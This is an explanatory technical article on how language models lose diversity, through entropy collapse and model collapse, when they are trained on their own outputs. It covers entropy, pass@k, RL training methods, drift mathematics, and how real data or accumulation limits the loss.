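# Diversity loss and entropy collapse in models trained on their own outputs

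## What does it mean for a language model to lose diversity?

A language model loses diversity when a stage of training narrows the range of text it produces. If the model is asked the same question a hundred times, its answers are more alike than they would have been before that stage. Training a model on its own outputs or those of earlier models can cause this loss, and such training is now routine. Developers fine-tune new models on text from older ones, and they improve a model's mathematics and coding by having it attempt problems and rewarding successful attempts.

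A model has several kinds of range, and it can lose one while keeping another. For example, it can stop using rare words but still express every opinion it could before, or settle on one opinion but keep phrasing it in new ways.

### Next tokens and sampling

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To generate a reply, software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and continues until the draw produces an end marker. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, sets out:

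$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here x is the prompt and y is a reply of T tokens. The model defines a distribution over the next token at each step, and these together determine its distribution over all possible replies.

A setting called temperature changes the spread of these distributions without any training. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, so a temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the tokens that were already likely, and one above 1 spreads it more evenly. Anyone comparing the diversity of two models has to use the same temperature for both, or at least report it.

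### Entropy

Entropy is the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Suppose a prompt reads "My favourite fruit is" and only four continuations are possible. The table shows the entropy calculation for a model that spreads its probability across them and for one that concentrates it.

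| Next token | Spread: p | Spread: −p ln p | Peaked: p | Peaked: −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.25 | 0.347 | 0.97 | 0.030 |
| mango | 0.25 | 0.347 | 0.01 | 0.046 |
| pear | 0.25 | 0.347 | 0.01 | 0.046 |
| plum | 0.25 | 0.347 | 0.01 | 0.046 |
| Entropy | | 1.386 | | 0.168 |

Entropy is measured in nats here because the logarithm is natural. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of options, which is easier to picture. This number is 4 for the spread model and about 1.2 for the peaked one. The peaked model can still produce "plum", about once in a hundred draws.

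Low entropy is not a fault in itself. After "The capital of France is", a good model should put nearly all its probability on one token. Calibration is a separate property: how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

During reinforcement learning, engineers track policy entropy, the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions over its own sampled responses. "Policy" is the field's word for the model in training. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, compute policy entropy by adding up the entropy at every position of every sampled response and dividing by the total number of tokens. Entropy collapse is a rapid fall of this average to a very low level.

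### Four things that can shrink separately

Average per-token entropy is convenient to log, but Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, distinguish it from the entropy of the complete reply. Both can differ greatly from what a reader would call variety. Suppose a model writes a 100-token solution to a geometry problem. At the first token it chooses between an algebraic and a geometric method with equal probability, and every later token is certain. The entropy of the whole reply is ln 2, or 0.693, and the average per token is only 0.007. A second model always uses algebra but chooses between two equally likely synonyms at ten points. It has 1,024 possible wordings, a whole-reply entropy of 6.93 and a per-token average of 0.069. Both measures are about ten times higher for the second model, even though it uses only one method and the first uses two.

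Token-level entropy, variety of wording, and variety of distinct solutions or opinions are three different quantities. Variety of wording differs from token-level entropy because it depends on which tokens the choices fall on and how they combine. One model might recommend Lisbon for a holiday in a hundred different ways, such as "Go to Lisbon", "I'd pick Lisbon" and "Lisbon is hard to beat", without ever naming another city. Another might always write "You should visit" and finish the sentence with Lisbon, Kyoto, Oaxaca or Tbilisi. A program that counts distinct phrases would rate the first model as more diverse, though the second gives a traveller more options.

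The relation between wording and substance has an exact form. Let Y be the reply and Z the group it belongs to, where replies share a group if they use the same core strategy. Then

$$H(Y) = H(Z) + \mathbb{E}_Z\,[H(Y \mid Z)]$$

The first term on the right is the entropy across strategies, and the second is the average entropy of the wordings within a strategy. Yu and colleagues apply this to replies that reach the correct answer by valid reasoning, and convert the strategy term into an effective number of strategies, as in the fruit example. A model that splits its correct solutions evenly among three methods has three effective strategies. If it uses one method 90% of the time and each of the others 5%, it has about 1.5. The result depends on someone's judgment of which replies share a strategy or an opinion, so Yu and colleagues had people audit their grouping.

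They also separate successful attempts from failed ones, because the total entropy recorded in the training log doesn't show which kind of variety was lost. Total entropy falls when a model stops making many different mistakes, which few people would object to, but it can fall by the same amount when the model abandons all but one of its correct methods.

The fourth quantity, coverage, is the set of problems in a collection that a model solves at least once within a large, stated number of attempts. A model can have full coverage with only one fixed solution to each problem, or produce five methods for each problem it can solve but no longer solve the hardest tenth of the collection. The number of attempts must be stated because language models generally give every token a probability above zero, so almost any model would eventually produce almost any answer if given unlimited attempts.

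### Measuring coverage with pass@k

The usual measurement is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, shows three problems on which a single attempt by the largest model succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. By the formula, a hundred attempts at the third problem would include at least one correct answer about 39% of the time, and a thousand attempts would about 99% of the time.

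In practice p is unknown. Chen and colleagues draw n samples for each problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to pick k of the n samples, and the numerator is the number of ways to pick k wrong ones, so the fraction is the share of possible batches of k that contain no correct answer. With ten samples, two of them correct, and k = 5, there are 252 possible batches, of which 56 contain only wrong answers. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

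Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into the first formula gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67. Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased, with results that are too low on average. Because (1 − p)^k is curved, the effects of overestimating and underestimating p do not cancel. Their formula is unbiased because any k of the n samples are a fair trial of k attempts, and the formula averages over all such trials. The difference is small when there are many samples. With 200 correct out of 1,000, their formula gives 0.673 and the first gives 0.672. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) shows that for k = 1, the unbiased formula reduces to the success rate c/n.

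An unbiased estimate is still noisy. Chen and colleagues used 200 samples per problem for k up to 100. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), which studies a different family of language models, treats a sample count of two to four times k as enough for a stable estimate.

Researchers then average pass@k over a set of problems, and the choice of k can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose one model always solves 60 of 100 problems and never solves the other 40, so it scores 60% at every k. A second model solves each of the 100 problems on 30% of its attempts, so it scores 30% at k = 1 and 97% at k = 10. The first model is better for someone who wants one answer, but the second has wider coverage, which a test at k = 1 would not show.

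Temperature has a similar effect within a single model. For one Codex model of 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8. Over a hundred attempts, more variety can raise the chance that at least one works, even if each is a little less likely to work.

### The training methods

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Later training stages adjust the model. Here, "base model" means the model a given stage starts from, whatever training it has already had.

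**Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model on prompts paired with finished replies, raising the probability of each token in those replies. As in pretraining, the loss is the negative log-probability of the text, but it usually excludes the prompt's tokens. The replies can come from people or from another model. The training data does not include examples of replies to avoid.

**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** begins with people comparing pairs of replies. A second model, the reward model, learns to score replies so that the gap between two scores predicts which reply people prefer. The language model then generates replies, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of the replies that score well.

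**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** has the same objective but doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains the model to widen the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies in each pair, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Basic DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, so the model being trained need not have written any of the text.

**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** replaces the reward model with an automatic check. A program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or runs generated code against unit tests. The reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 otherwise. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) contrasts this use of a program as the judge with the learned judge used in preference training.

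**Group relative policy optimization (GRPO)**, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a common algorithm for RLVR. For each prompt the model samples a group of answers, and each answer receives an **advantage**, a number for how much better it scored than the average of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change these probabilities. If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. The formula doesn't account for novelty, so an ingenious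 correct solution gets the same advantage as a routine one.

The **KL penalty** keeps training from moving the model too far. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the difference between two distributions P and Q:

$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. The divergence of the peaked fruit distribution from the spread one is 1.22 nats. In training, Q is a frozen reference model, usually the base model, and the objective subtracts the divergence, multiplied by a constant β, from the reward. Lambert derives the policy that maximizes this objective. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by e^(r/β), where r is the reward, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. At β = 0.5, a correct reply with reward 1 gains a factor of 7.4 over a wrong one with reward 0. At β = 0.1, the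 factor is about 22,000. A small β therefore permits severe concentration. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have removed the divergence penalty altogether to let the model explore further from its starting point.

### Three ways a model trains on its own outputs

In retraining on unfiltered samples, a model generates text and the next model trains on all of it with the ordinary next-token loss. The next model cannot learn what the sample leaves out, and rare items are the most likely to be missing. Successive models therefore typically lose the edges of the distribution, such as unusual facts, words and styles. Researchers call the resulting degradation over generations model collapse, though they define the term in different ways.

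In retraining on selected samples, the model writes several replies to each prompt, a judge (a reward model, a checker or a person) scores them, and the model is then trained on the best ones with supervised fine-tuning. Lambert calls the version with a reward model rejection sampling and describes it as the most basic RLHF technique. A reply can disappear because it was rare or because the judge ranked it low, so even common replies can be lost. If the judge consistently favors certain kinds of replies, the model can lose variety in its wording and in the distinct answers it gives.

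Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts feeds its outputs back into training much faster. The model samples answers, the rewards are used to update its parameters, and the updated model generates the next batch, perhaps thousands of times in one run. Unlike retraining on selected samples, this method also uses failed attempts, since a negative advantage lowers the probability of an answer. The first loss to look for is in token-level entropy, but a loss of coverage is more serious because the model can't be rewarded for a method it has stopped trying. Both RLHF and RLVR work this way, with RLHF using a reward model in place of a checker. DPO does so only if developers keep generating new pairs from the current model.

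Actual training runs combine these methods. According to Lambert, DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 in four stages. It first fine-tuned the model on more than 100,000 heavily filtered reasoning samples from an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint, then trained it with a long run of RLVR. Next, it used rejection sampling on that model's outputs to assemble about 800,000 fine-tuning examples, and it finished with another round of reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. If a model's answers are less varied after such a sequence than before it, we can't tell from the outputs alone which stage was responsible.

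## Why does a model retrained on its own samples forget rare cases?

Suppose each new model trains only on an unfiltered, fixed-size corpus generated by the previous model. Because the corpus is a finite sample, it contains some rare items too often, some too seldom and some not at all, and the new model learns these slightly wrong frequencies. The corpus it generates then adds new errors to the old ones. An item's frequency can rise and fall for many generations, but once it reaches zero it stays there, because later models have no other source from which to relearn the item. Rare items are the most likely to be lost this way because their frequencies start closest to zero.

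### One case in a thousand

Take a case that a model produces with probability 0.001, such as an unusual diagnosis in a set of short medical notes, and draw 1,000 notes. On average, the diagnosis appears once. The chance that it doesn't appear at all is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

If the next model copies the frequencies in its training sample, it gives a missing diagnosis probability zero, and every later sample will lack that diagnosis too. The diagnosis has a 37% chance of appearing once, an 18% chance of appearing twice and an 8% chance of appearing more often, which would give it a probability of 0.001, 0.002 or higher in the next model. If its probability is 0.001 again, it has the same 37% chance of being missing from the next sample. Overall, it has a 47% chance of surviving two rounds and a 16% chance of surviving ten.

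Averaging over many repetitions of this experiment would hide the loss, because the average frequency of the diagnosis stays at 0.001 however many rounds are run. After ten rounds, the models in 84% of the repetitions no longer produce the diagnosis, and the rest produce it, on average, about six times as often as they should.

Population geneticists call this process genetic drift. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) proves that retraining a simple word-frequency model on its own output is exactly the Wright–Fisher process, the standard mathematical model of drift. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, compares the process to rare surnames vanishing from small villages even though nothing selects against them. With n samples per generation, the probability that two random draws differ falls on average to (1 − 1/n) of its previous value each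 generation.

Eventually only one item is left. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a simplified next-token model and shows that each token's chance of being the one left equals its original probability. By the same rule, the diagnosis has a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming the only thing the model produces.

Neural networks don't exactly copy the frequencies in their training data. They usually give some probability to things they have never seen, so a missing case can return, but the training data no longer indicate how common it should be. In Gilestro's experiments with small networks, two sequence generators spread probability onto unseen items and lost variety more slowly than drift predicts. An image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and lost variety faster, going from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen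 generations. Counting the surviving kinds can understate the loss in networks of the first type, which may keep every item but produce them in the wrong proportions.

### A bell curve that narrows

The second standard example is a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which a mean and a variance describe completely. Each generation draws n numbers from the current curve and fits a new one to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the points from their own mean. That mean sits in the middle of those particular points, so the distances come out slightly smaller than distances from the true mean would. The expected result is

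$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{\sigma}^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2$$

With n = 100, each generation loses 1% of the variance in expectation. After 100 generations 0.99¹⁰⁰ of it is left, or about 37%.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects this bias and keeps the expected variance the same from one generation to the next. Even with this correction, the variance goes to zero in almost every lineage.

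Each refit multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and a long product of such factors usually shrinks. The same happens to a sum of money that each coin flip multiplies by either 1.5 or 0.5. The average factor is 1, but one gain and one loss leave 0.75 of the original sum. After 50 gains and 50 losses, less than a millionth remains. The average over all sequences of flips is still equal to the original sum, because a few sequences with unusually many gains grow very large.

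For the Gaussian, the factor is a chi-squared variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by n − 1:

$$\sigma_{k+1}^2 = \sigma_k^2 \cdot \frac{\chi^2_{n-1}}{n-1}$$

The logarithm of this factor averages about −1/(n − 1). The log of the variance is therefore a random walk with a downward trend, and by the law of large numbers it falls without limit. Even with the corrected estimator, a typical lineage with n = 100 has about 36% of its variance left after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the variance goes to zero with probability one.

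In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) simulated 10,000 lineages of a similar kind, with 100 samples per generation, a known mean and a starting variance of 1. The share of lineages with a variance below 0.05 rose from about 10% after 100 generations to over 70% after 500. Meanwhile, the largest variance in any lineage passed 10,000.

Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same process has collapsed. The expected variance never changes. The expected squared error of the variance grows without bound, but only because a few lineages become far too diverse. Most lineages end up with almost no diversity. Xu and colleagues argue for a definition based on what probably happens in one lineage, since a developer of large language models trains only one and never sees the average of thousands. Their argument is hard to dispute where diversity is the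 concern, because averaging lets the few extremely diverse lineages cancel out the loss in all the others.

### The 2024 experiment

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues popularized the term "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in July 2024. They describe an early stage, in which a model begins to lose the tails of the original distribution, and a late stage, in which its output bears little resemblance to that distribution and often has much less variance.

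They trace the process to three sources of error. The main one is statistical approximation error, which comes from finite samples and would disappear if the samples were infinite. It is the only error in the diagnosis example. Functional expressivity error arises when a model can't represent the data, such as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps. By itself, this error occurs only in the first generation, since every later generation fits data that a single bell curve produced. Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, such as biases in gradient descent or the choice of objective.

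Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 on wikitext2 before any fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real text. The fine-tuned model was then given each 64-token block of the original training text and generated the next 64 tokens. These continuations became the next training set.

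The paper gives the loss of performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" when later training sets contain no original data, which is hard to reconcile with its figure of 34 for the first model. Keeping a random 10% of the original data led to only minor degradation. The generated text got visibly worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a garbled paragraph on architecture, the fifth generation produced a list of languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of various colors. Penalizing repeated phrases didn't help and roughly doubled the perplexity.

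A larger share of the later models' output was text to which the original model assigned a high probability, which fits a loss of rare cases. But the output also included text that the original model would never have produced, so the experiment showed accumulating errors as well as narrowing.

Two details of the design make it hard to tell how much of the loss came from sampling. Shumailov and colleagues wrote the continuations with beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step instead of drawing tokens at random. This method itself removes rare words. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes the same effect for low temperatures and for sampling rules that allow only the most probable tokens. However, human text prompted every generation, which would tend to keep the output closer to the original.

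Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, reran the experiment without either feature. Le sampled text from OPT-125m at temperature 1, prompting it with only a start token, and in each generation fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the generated text. Over ten generations, perplexity on human text rose from 47 to 102, and the corpus kept 59% of its rare words, compared with the 33% that drift alone would have left. Le suggests that the pretrained weights resupplied the missing words, since every generation started from them.

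### How fast the loss proceeds

Le also tested trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. These models are crude, but their contents can be counted exactly. Le trained them on 30,000 tokens of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or of *Moby-Dick* and counted as rare any word outside the 1,000 most frequent. After twelve generations, about four in five rare words had disappeared, and the model was writing phrases such as "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept". A calculation from word frequencies alone, with nothing fitted to the results, predicted the surviving share of rare words to within one percentage point.

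A small neural network that writes one character at a time did much worse, keeping 4% of the rare words after six generations. It misspelled most of them on the first copy, so most of the damage came from the network rather than the sample.

For pure sampling loss, Suresh and colleagues give a formula. If a word occurs λ times in the original corpus and every generation's corpus has the same size, the chance that the word is still present after k generations is at least

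$$1 - e^{-\lambda g_k}$$

Here g₁ = 1 and g_{k+1} = 1 − e^(−g_k), so g_k stays between 1/k and 3/k. The formula is close to exact for rare words and gives these chances of survival.

| Occurrences in the original corpus | After 1 generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |

A word that is ten times as common lasts roughly ten times as long. Suresh and colleagues tested the formula on word-sequence models that generated a million tokens of text per generation, and the results matched it well. In the Gaussian case, the number of generations before the variance disappears is likewise proportional to the number of samples. They conclude that forgetting takes a long time in such simple settings.

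For a language model, the relevant sample can be much smaller than the corpus. Seddik and colleagues analyze the next token after a given context (the text that precedes it), so their sample size n counts only the training examples that share that context. The expected number of generations until only one token remains is at least of order n and at most of order n², and their simulations suggest it is close to n. A corpus of billions of tokens might contain only a handful of examples of a given context. In their model, less usual ways of finishing a specific sentence could therefore disappear within a few generations, even while a common word lasts almost indefinitely. Real networks share information between similar contexts, which should reduce this effect.

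How quickly a model appears to lose diversity also depends on the measure. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They argue that variance takes too many rounds of retraining to vanish for its loss to matter in practice. But when they retrained such a model on its own images of animals and vehicles, the entropy of the training set fell sharply. The images gathered into many tight clusters while their overall spread stayed fairly stable, so tracking variance would have missed most of the change. After several rounds, the model could only copy its training images.

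### Predicting the loss from one generation

Training a long chain of models to find out whether it forgets rare cases takes a lot of compute. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, ask whether information from single rounds of training is enough to predict the outcome of six rounds.

In each round, Zhang and colleagues train a generator on 128 examples, some of them fresh real data and the rest output from the previous generator, often with added noise. A small share of the real data belongs to a rare group, and the most typical members of that group form its core. The researchers forecast the probability that after six rounds the core will have shrunk to less than half its proper share. They use probability theory to calculate the exact distribution of the number of rare examples in the next training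 set, and separate one-round training runs to measure how a generator responds to a set with a given number of them. They chain these two steps six times to get the forecast, which they fixed before running the full chains.

Across ten kinds of generator for points in a plane, the method's average error was between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points for nine and 16.4 points for the tenth, a type of diffusion model. That model's own errors built up from round to round, so a late generation no longer behaved like the ones used for calibration. When Zhang and colleagues cut its sampling procedure short, the build-up stopped and the method's error fell to 4.9 points. The method still needs a few short pilot chains to supply realistic starting points.

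In a test on images of T-shirts and bags, with bags as the rarer group, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the output as bags after six rounds of retraining with noise. But the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share. The bag count stayed up because some T-shirts had drifted across the classifier's boundary and were counted as bags.

Zhang and colleagues did not test language models, so their forecasts are not evidence about them. The nearest equivalent for text is Le's drift calculation. It was almost exact for trigram models, but for OPT-125m it predicted that only slightly more than half the actual number of surviving rare words would survive.

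### Eight definitions of collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term, often more than one in the same paper. Several definitions concern the model's error on real data, called population risk.

| Definition | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic increase in error | Error on real data rises quickly and severely, though papers often don't say how severely |
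| Any increase in error | The model does worse than one trained on real data alone |
| Diverging error | Error grows without bound over the generations |
| Collapsing variance | The variety of the output shrinks towards zero |
| Changed scaling law | Additional data improves the model at a different rate than real data would |
| Lost or blurred modes | Whole groups in the real data disappear or merge |
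| Lost tails | Rare cases disappear |
| Invented data | The model produces things that the real distribution doesn't contain |

Only variance, modes and tails directly describe diversity. A model's error can rise while its output stays as varied as before, and a model can lose its rarest cases with hardly any change in average error.

One set of results on artificial faces counts as collapse under one definition but not under another. Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly trained an image generator on a growing collection of images that included its own output. The generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. They called this collapse because the error had increased. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped growing. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the first team defined collapse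 as any increase in error, and the second defined it as diverging error.

According to the Gaussian theorem in the *Nature* paper, the variance goes to zero and the expected distance from the original distribution goes to infinity. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the growing distance to the mean wandering away, not to the shrinking variance. The mean wanders away only on average across lineages. Suresh and colleagues show that within any one lineage it settles down, because its steps get smaller as the variance shrinks.

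Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the OPT-125m result. They read the curves in an earlier version of the paper as showing an error that rises, falls slightly and levels off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. In their view, this counts as collapse only because later models invent text that the original would never have written, not because error diverges or modes or tails are lost. Le's rerun with random sampling conflicts with this view, at least on the tails. Le counted rare words directly and found that 41% of them were gone after ten generations.

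## When do real data, filtering or other models prevent the loss?

In most of the earlier experiments, each model learned mainly from text written by its predecessor. Developers rarely train that way, because they also keep old corpora, collect new text from people, filter out text they consider poor, and pick up the output of other companies' models. Keeping the original data stops a model's average error from growing without limit, but improving on the first model requires new information from outside the training loop. Neither the original data nor the new information guarantees that rare cases keep their proper share.

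### Replacing, accumulating and a fixed budget

In the earlier example, one of 1,000 medical notes contains a rare diagnosis. Suppose each model writes 1,000 more. Under replacement, each model trains only on the newest 1,000 notes, and after ten rounds 84% of lineages no longer produce the diagnosis. Under accumulation, each model trains on every note so far. The original note stays in the pool, so when the pool holds 10,000 notes, a model that copies frequencies still gives the diagnosis a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. Under a fixed budget, every note goes into the pool, but each model trains on a random 1,000 of them. If only one note in a pool of 10,000 has the diagnosis, a model has a 90% chance of missing it, but the note stays in the pool and a later model can still train on it.

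*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacement with accumulation by pretraining chains of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories. This is a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so "real" here only means "original". Each model was trained from scratch and then generated a new collection as large as the first. The error on held-out original stories rose each round with replacement, but stayed level or fell with accumulation. Larger training sets alone don't explain this, because chains trained on equally large but purely synthetic sets still got worse, though more slowly than with replacement.

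The team explains the difference with linear regression. Each model learns d weights from T examples per round, and the answers it generates contain noise with variance σ². Under accumulation, the i-th batch makes up 1/i of the pool, so its noise moves the fitted weights only 1/i as far as it would alone. The error is squared, so the batch contributes in proportion to 1/i²:

$$E_n = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

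If each round's synthetic data replaces the old data, every round adds its full noise, and the sum after n rounds is n. If developers discard the old data but generate as much synthetic data as the accumulated pool would have held, round i adds 1/i, and the sum grows logarithmically with n. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Models fitted | Replace | Replace with growing synthetic sets | Accumulate |
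|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

Models can lose variety even when their average error stays bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on celebrity portraits, replacing earlier data with generated images eventually reduced the output to a single type of face. Adding the generated images to the earlier data preserved major differences such as gender, but the models seemed to stop producing glasses and accessories, and the error kept rising slowly.

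In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) added the fixed budget and compared all three regimes on two statistical estimation tasks and on language-model fine-tuning. Under the fixed budget, the loss rose slowly, without the explosive growth seen under replacement. The originals lose influence gradually as the pool grows. In the medical notes example, a training set of 1,000 would contain about 100 originals when the pool holds ten batches and about 10 when it holds a hundred.

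Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, consider the fixed budget the most realistic regime. The documented training data of the Llama, GPT and Phi model families suggest that developers reuse old corpora and add new web text, but limited computing power keeps them from training on all of it. But these budgets grow. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Practice probably lies between a fixed budget and full accumulation.

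### What fresh real data adds

Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, prove that retraining cannot add information about the real world unless some enters from outside. If the new data depend on the real distribution only through the old data, then for any estimate based on the new data, some estimate based on the old data is at least as good. Reusing old real data doesn't change this.

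They then study a simplified next-token model that receives fresh real data and discards each old training set. In round t, a share r_t of the n_t training examples is new and real, and the previous model generates the rest. The training procedure treats both kinds alike. The expected squared error R follows

$$R_t = \frac{V}{n_t} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n_t}\right)(1-r_t)^2\, R_{t-1}$$

Here V is the probability that two tokens drawn from the real distribution differ. The first term is the sampling error of the new training set. The second is the error inherited from the previous model, which shrinks because that model supplies only part of the data. If the training set is large and stays the same size, the error settles at about 5.3 times the first model's error with a constant 10% share of real data, 2.3 times with 25%, and 1.3 times with 50%. If the training set grows without limit, any constant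 share of real data drives the error to zero.

A test with a small GPT-2 model on film plots roughly agreed. Training on synthetic plots alone raised perplexity sharply, while accumulating data kept it fairly steady. Two other runs added fresh plots in every round. One improved and the other stayed about level, but the paper's descriptions of them conflict, so it is unclear which schedule helped.

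How small can the real share become? Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, answer this for a Gaussian fitted to an accumulating pool. Each round adds a batch drawn partly from the real distribution and partly from the current fit. The fit converges to the truth exactly when

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} r_t\,\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty$$

Here n_t is the size of the batch and N_{t+1} the size of the pool after adding it, so each term is the fraction of the pool made up of that round's fresh real data. With equal batches, the terms are roughly r_t/t. Any constant real share, even 1%, meets the condition. A share that shrinks like 1/ln t also meets it, but one that shrinks like 1/√t does not. After a million rounds, 1/ln t is about 7%, while 1/√t is 0.1%. When the condition fails, the error levels off above zero instead of growing without limit.

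Convergence can be so slow that it has no practical value. If less than half of each new batch is synthetic, the error of the fitted mean falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the amount of data, as it would with real data alone. If more than half is synthetic, the error falls in proportion to N^(−2r), where r is the share of real data in each batch. Halving the error then takes 32 times as much data when 90% of each batch is synthetic, and about 10¹⁵ times as much when 99% is. Zhang and colleagues object that criteria of this kind describe infinitely many rounds, whereas actual training stops after a few and has limited real data.

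The result on variance matters more for diversity. Turgeman and Tirer show that under accumulation the expected variance never falls short by more than a fraction 2/n, where n is the number of real points at the start. With 100 points, the shortfall is at most 2%, even if no more real data is ever added. Under replacement, 63% of the expected variance disappears in 100 generations. Averages hid the loss in individual lineages before, but here the typical error is limited too. For a single variable and 100 starting points, the average absolute error of the variance stays below about 31% of the true variance, however many rounds follow. This rules out the earlier pattern, in which most lineages lost nearly all their variance.

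They also retrained a diffusion model on a growing pool of small photographs. With every share of real photographs they tested, the model's images stayed closer to real ones than they were at the start. With no real photographs, the images never improved. But when the synthetic share was high, the improvement stopped after a while, which the theory doesn't predict.

### How a 1% synthetic share can still do harm

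Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict all this: even 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. They study a regression model trained once on a mixture of real examples and synthetic ones with systematically wrong answers. When there are many more examples than weights, the error is approximately

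$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2c^2$$

Here n is the number of examples, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how far the synthetic answers deviate from the real ones. More data in the same mixture shrinks the first term but not the second, so it can't remove the harm from the synthetic share. Suppose σ² = 1, d = 100 and c² = 1. With 10% synthetic data, the second term is 0.01, and the two terms are equal at 10,000 examples. With 1%, the harm is small because the second term is only 0.0001, and the two terms are equal at a million examples.

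The main difference from Turgeman and Tirer's setting is the source of the synthetic data. In the regression model, the error in the synthetic data stays fixed while the training set grows. In the Gaussian model, the current fit generates the synthetic data, so that error shrinks as fresh real data improves the fit. The conflict with Gerstgrasser and colleagues is mostly about how collapse is defined. Dohmatob and colleagues also count it as collapse when error merely stops falling, which includes a chain that accumulates data without fresh real examples, even though its error stays bounded.

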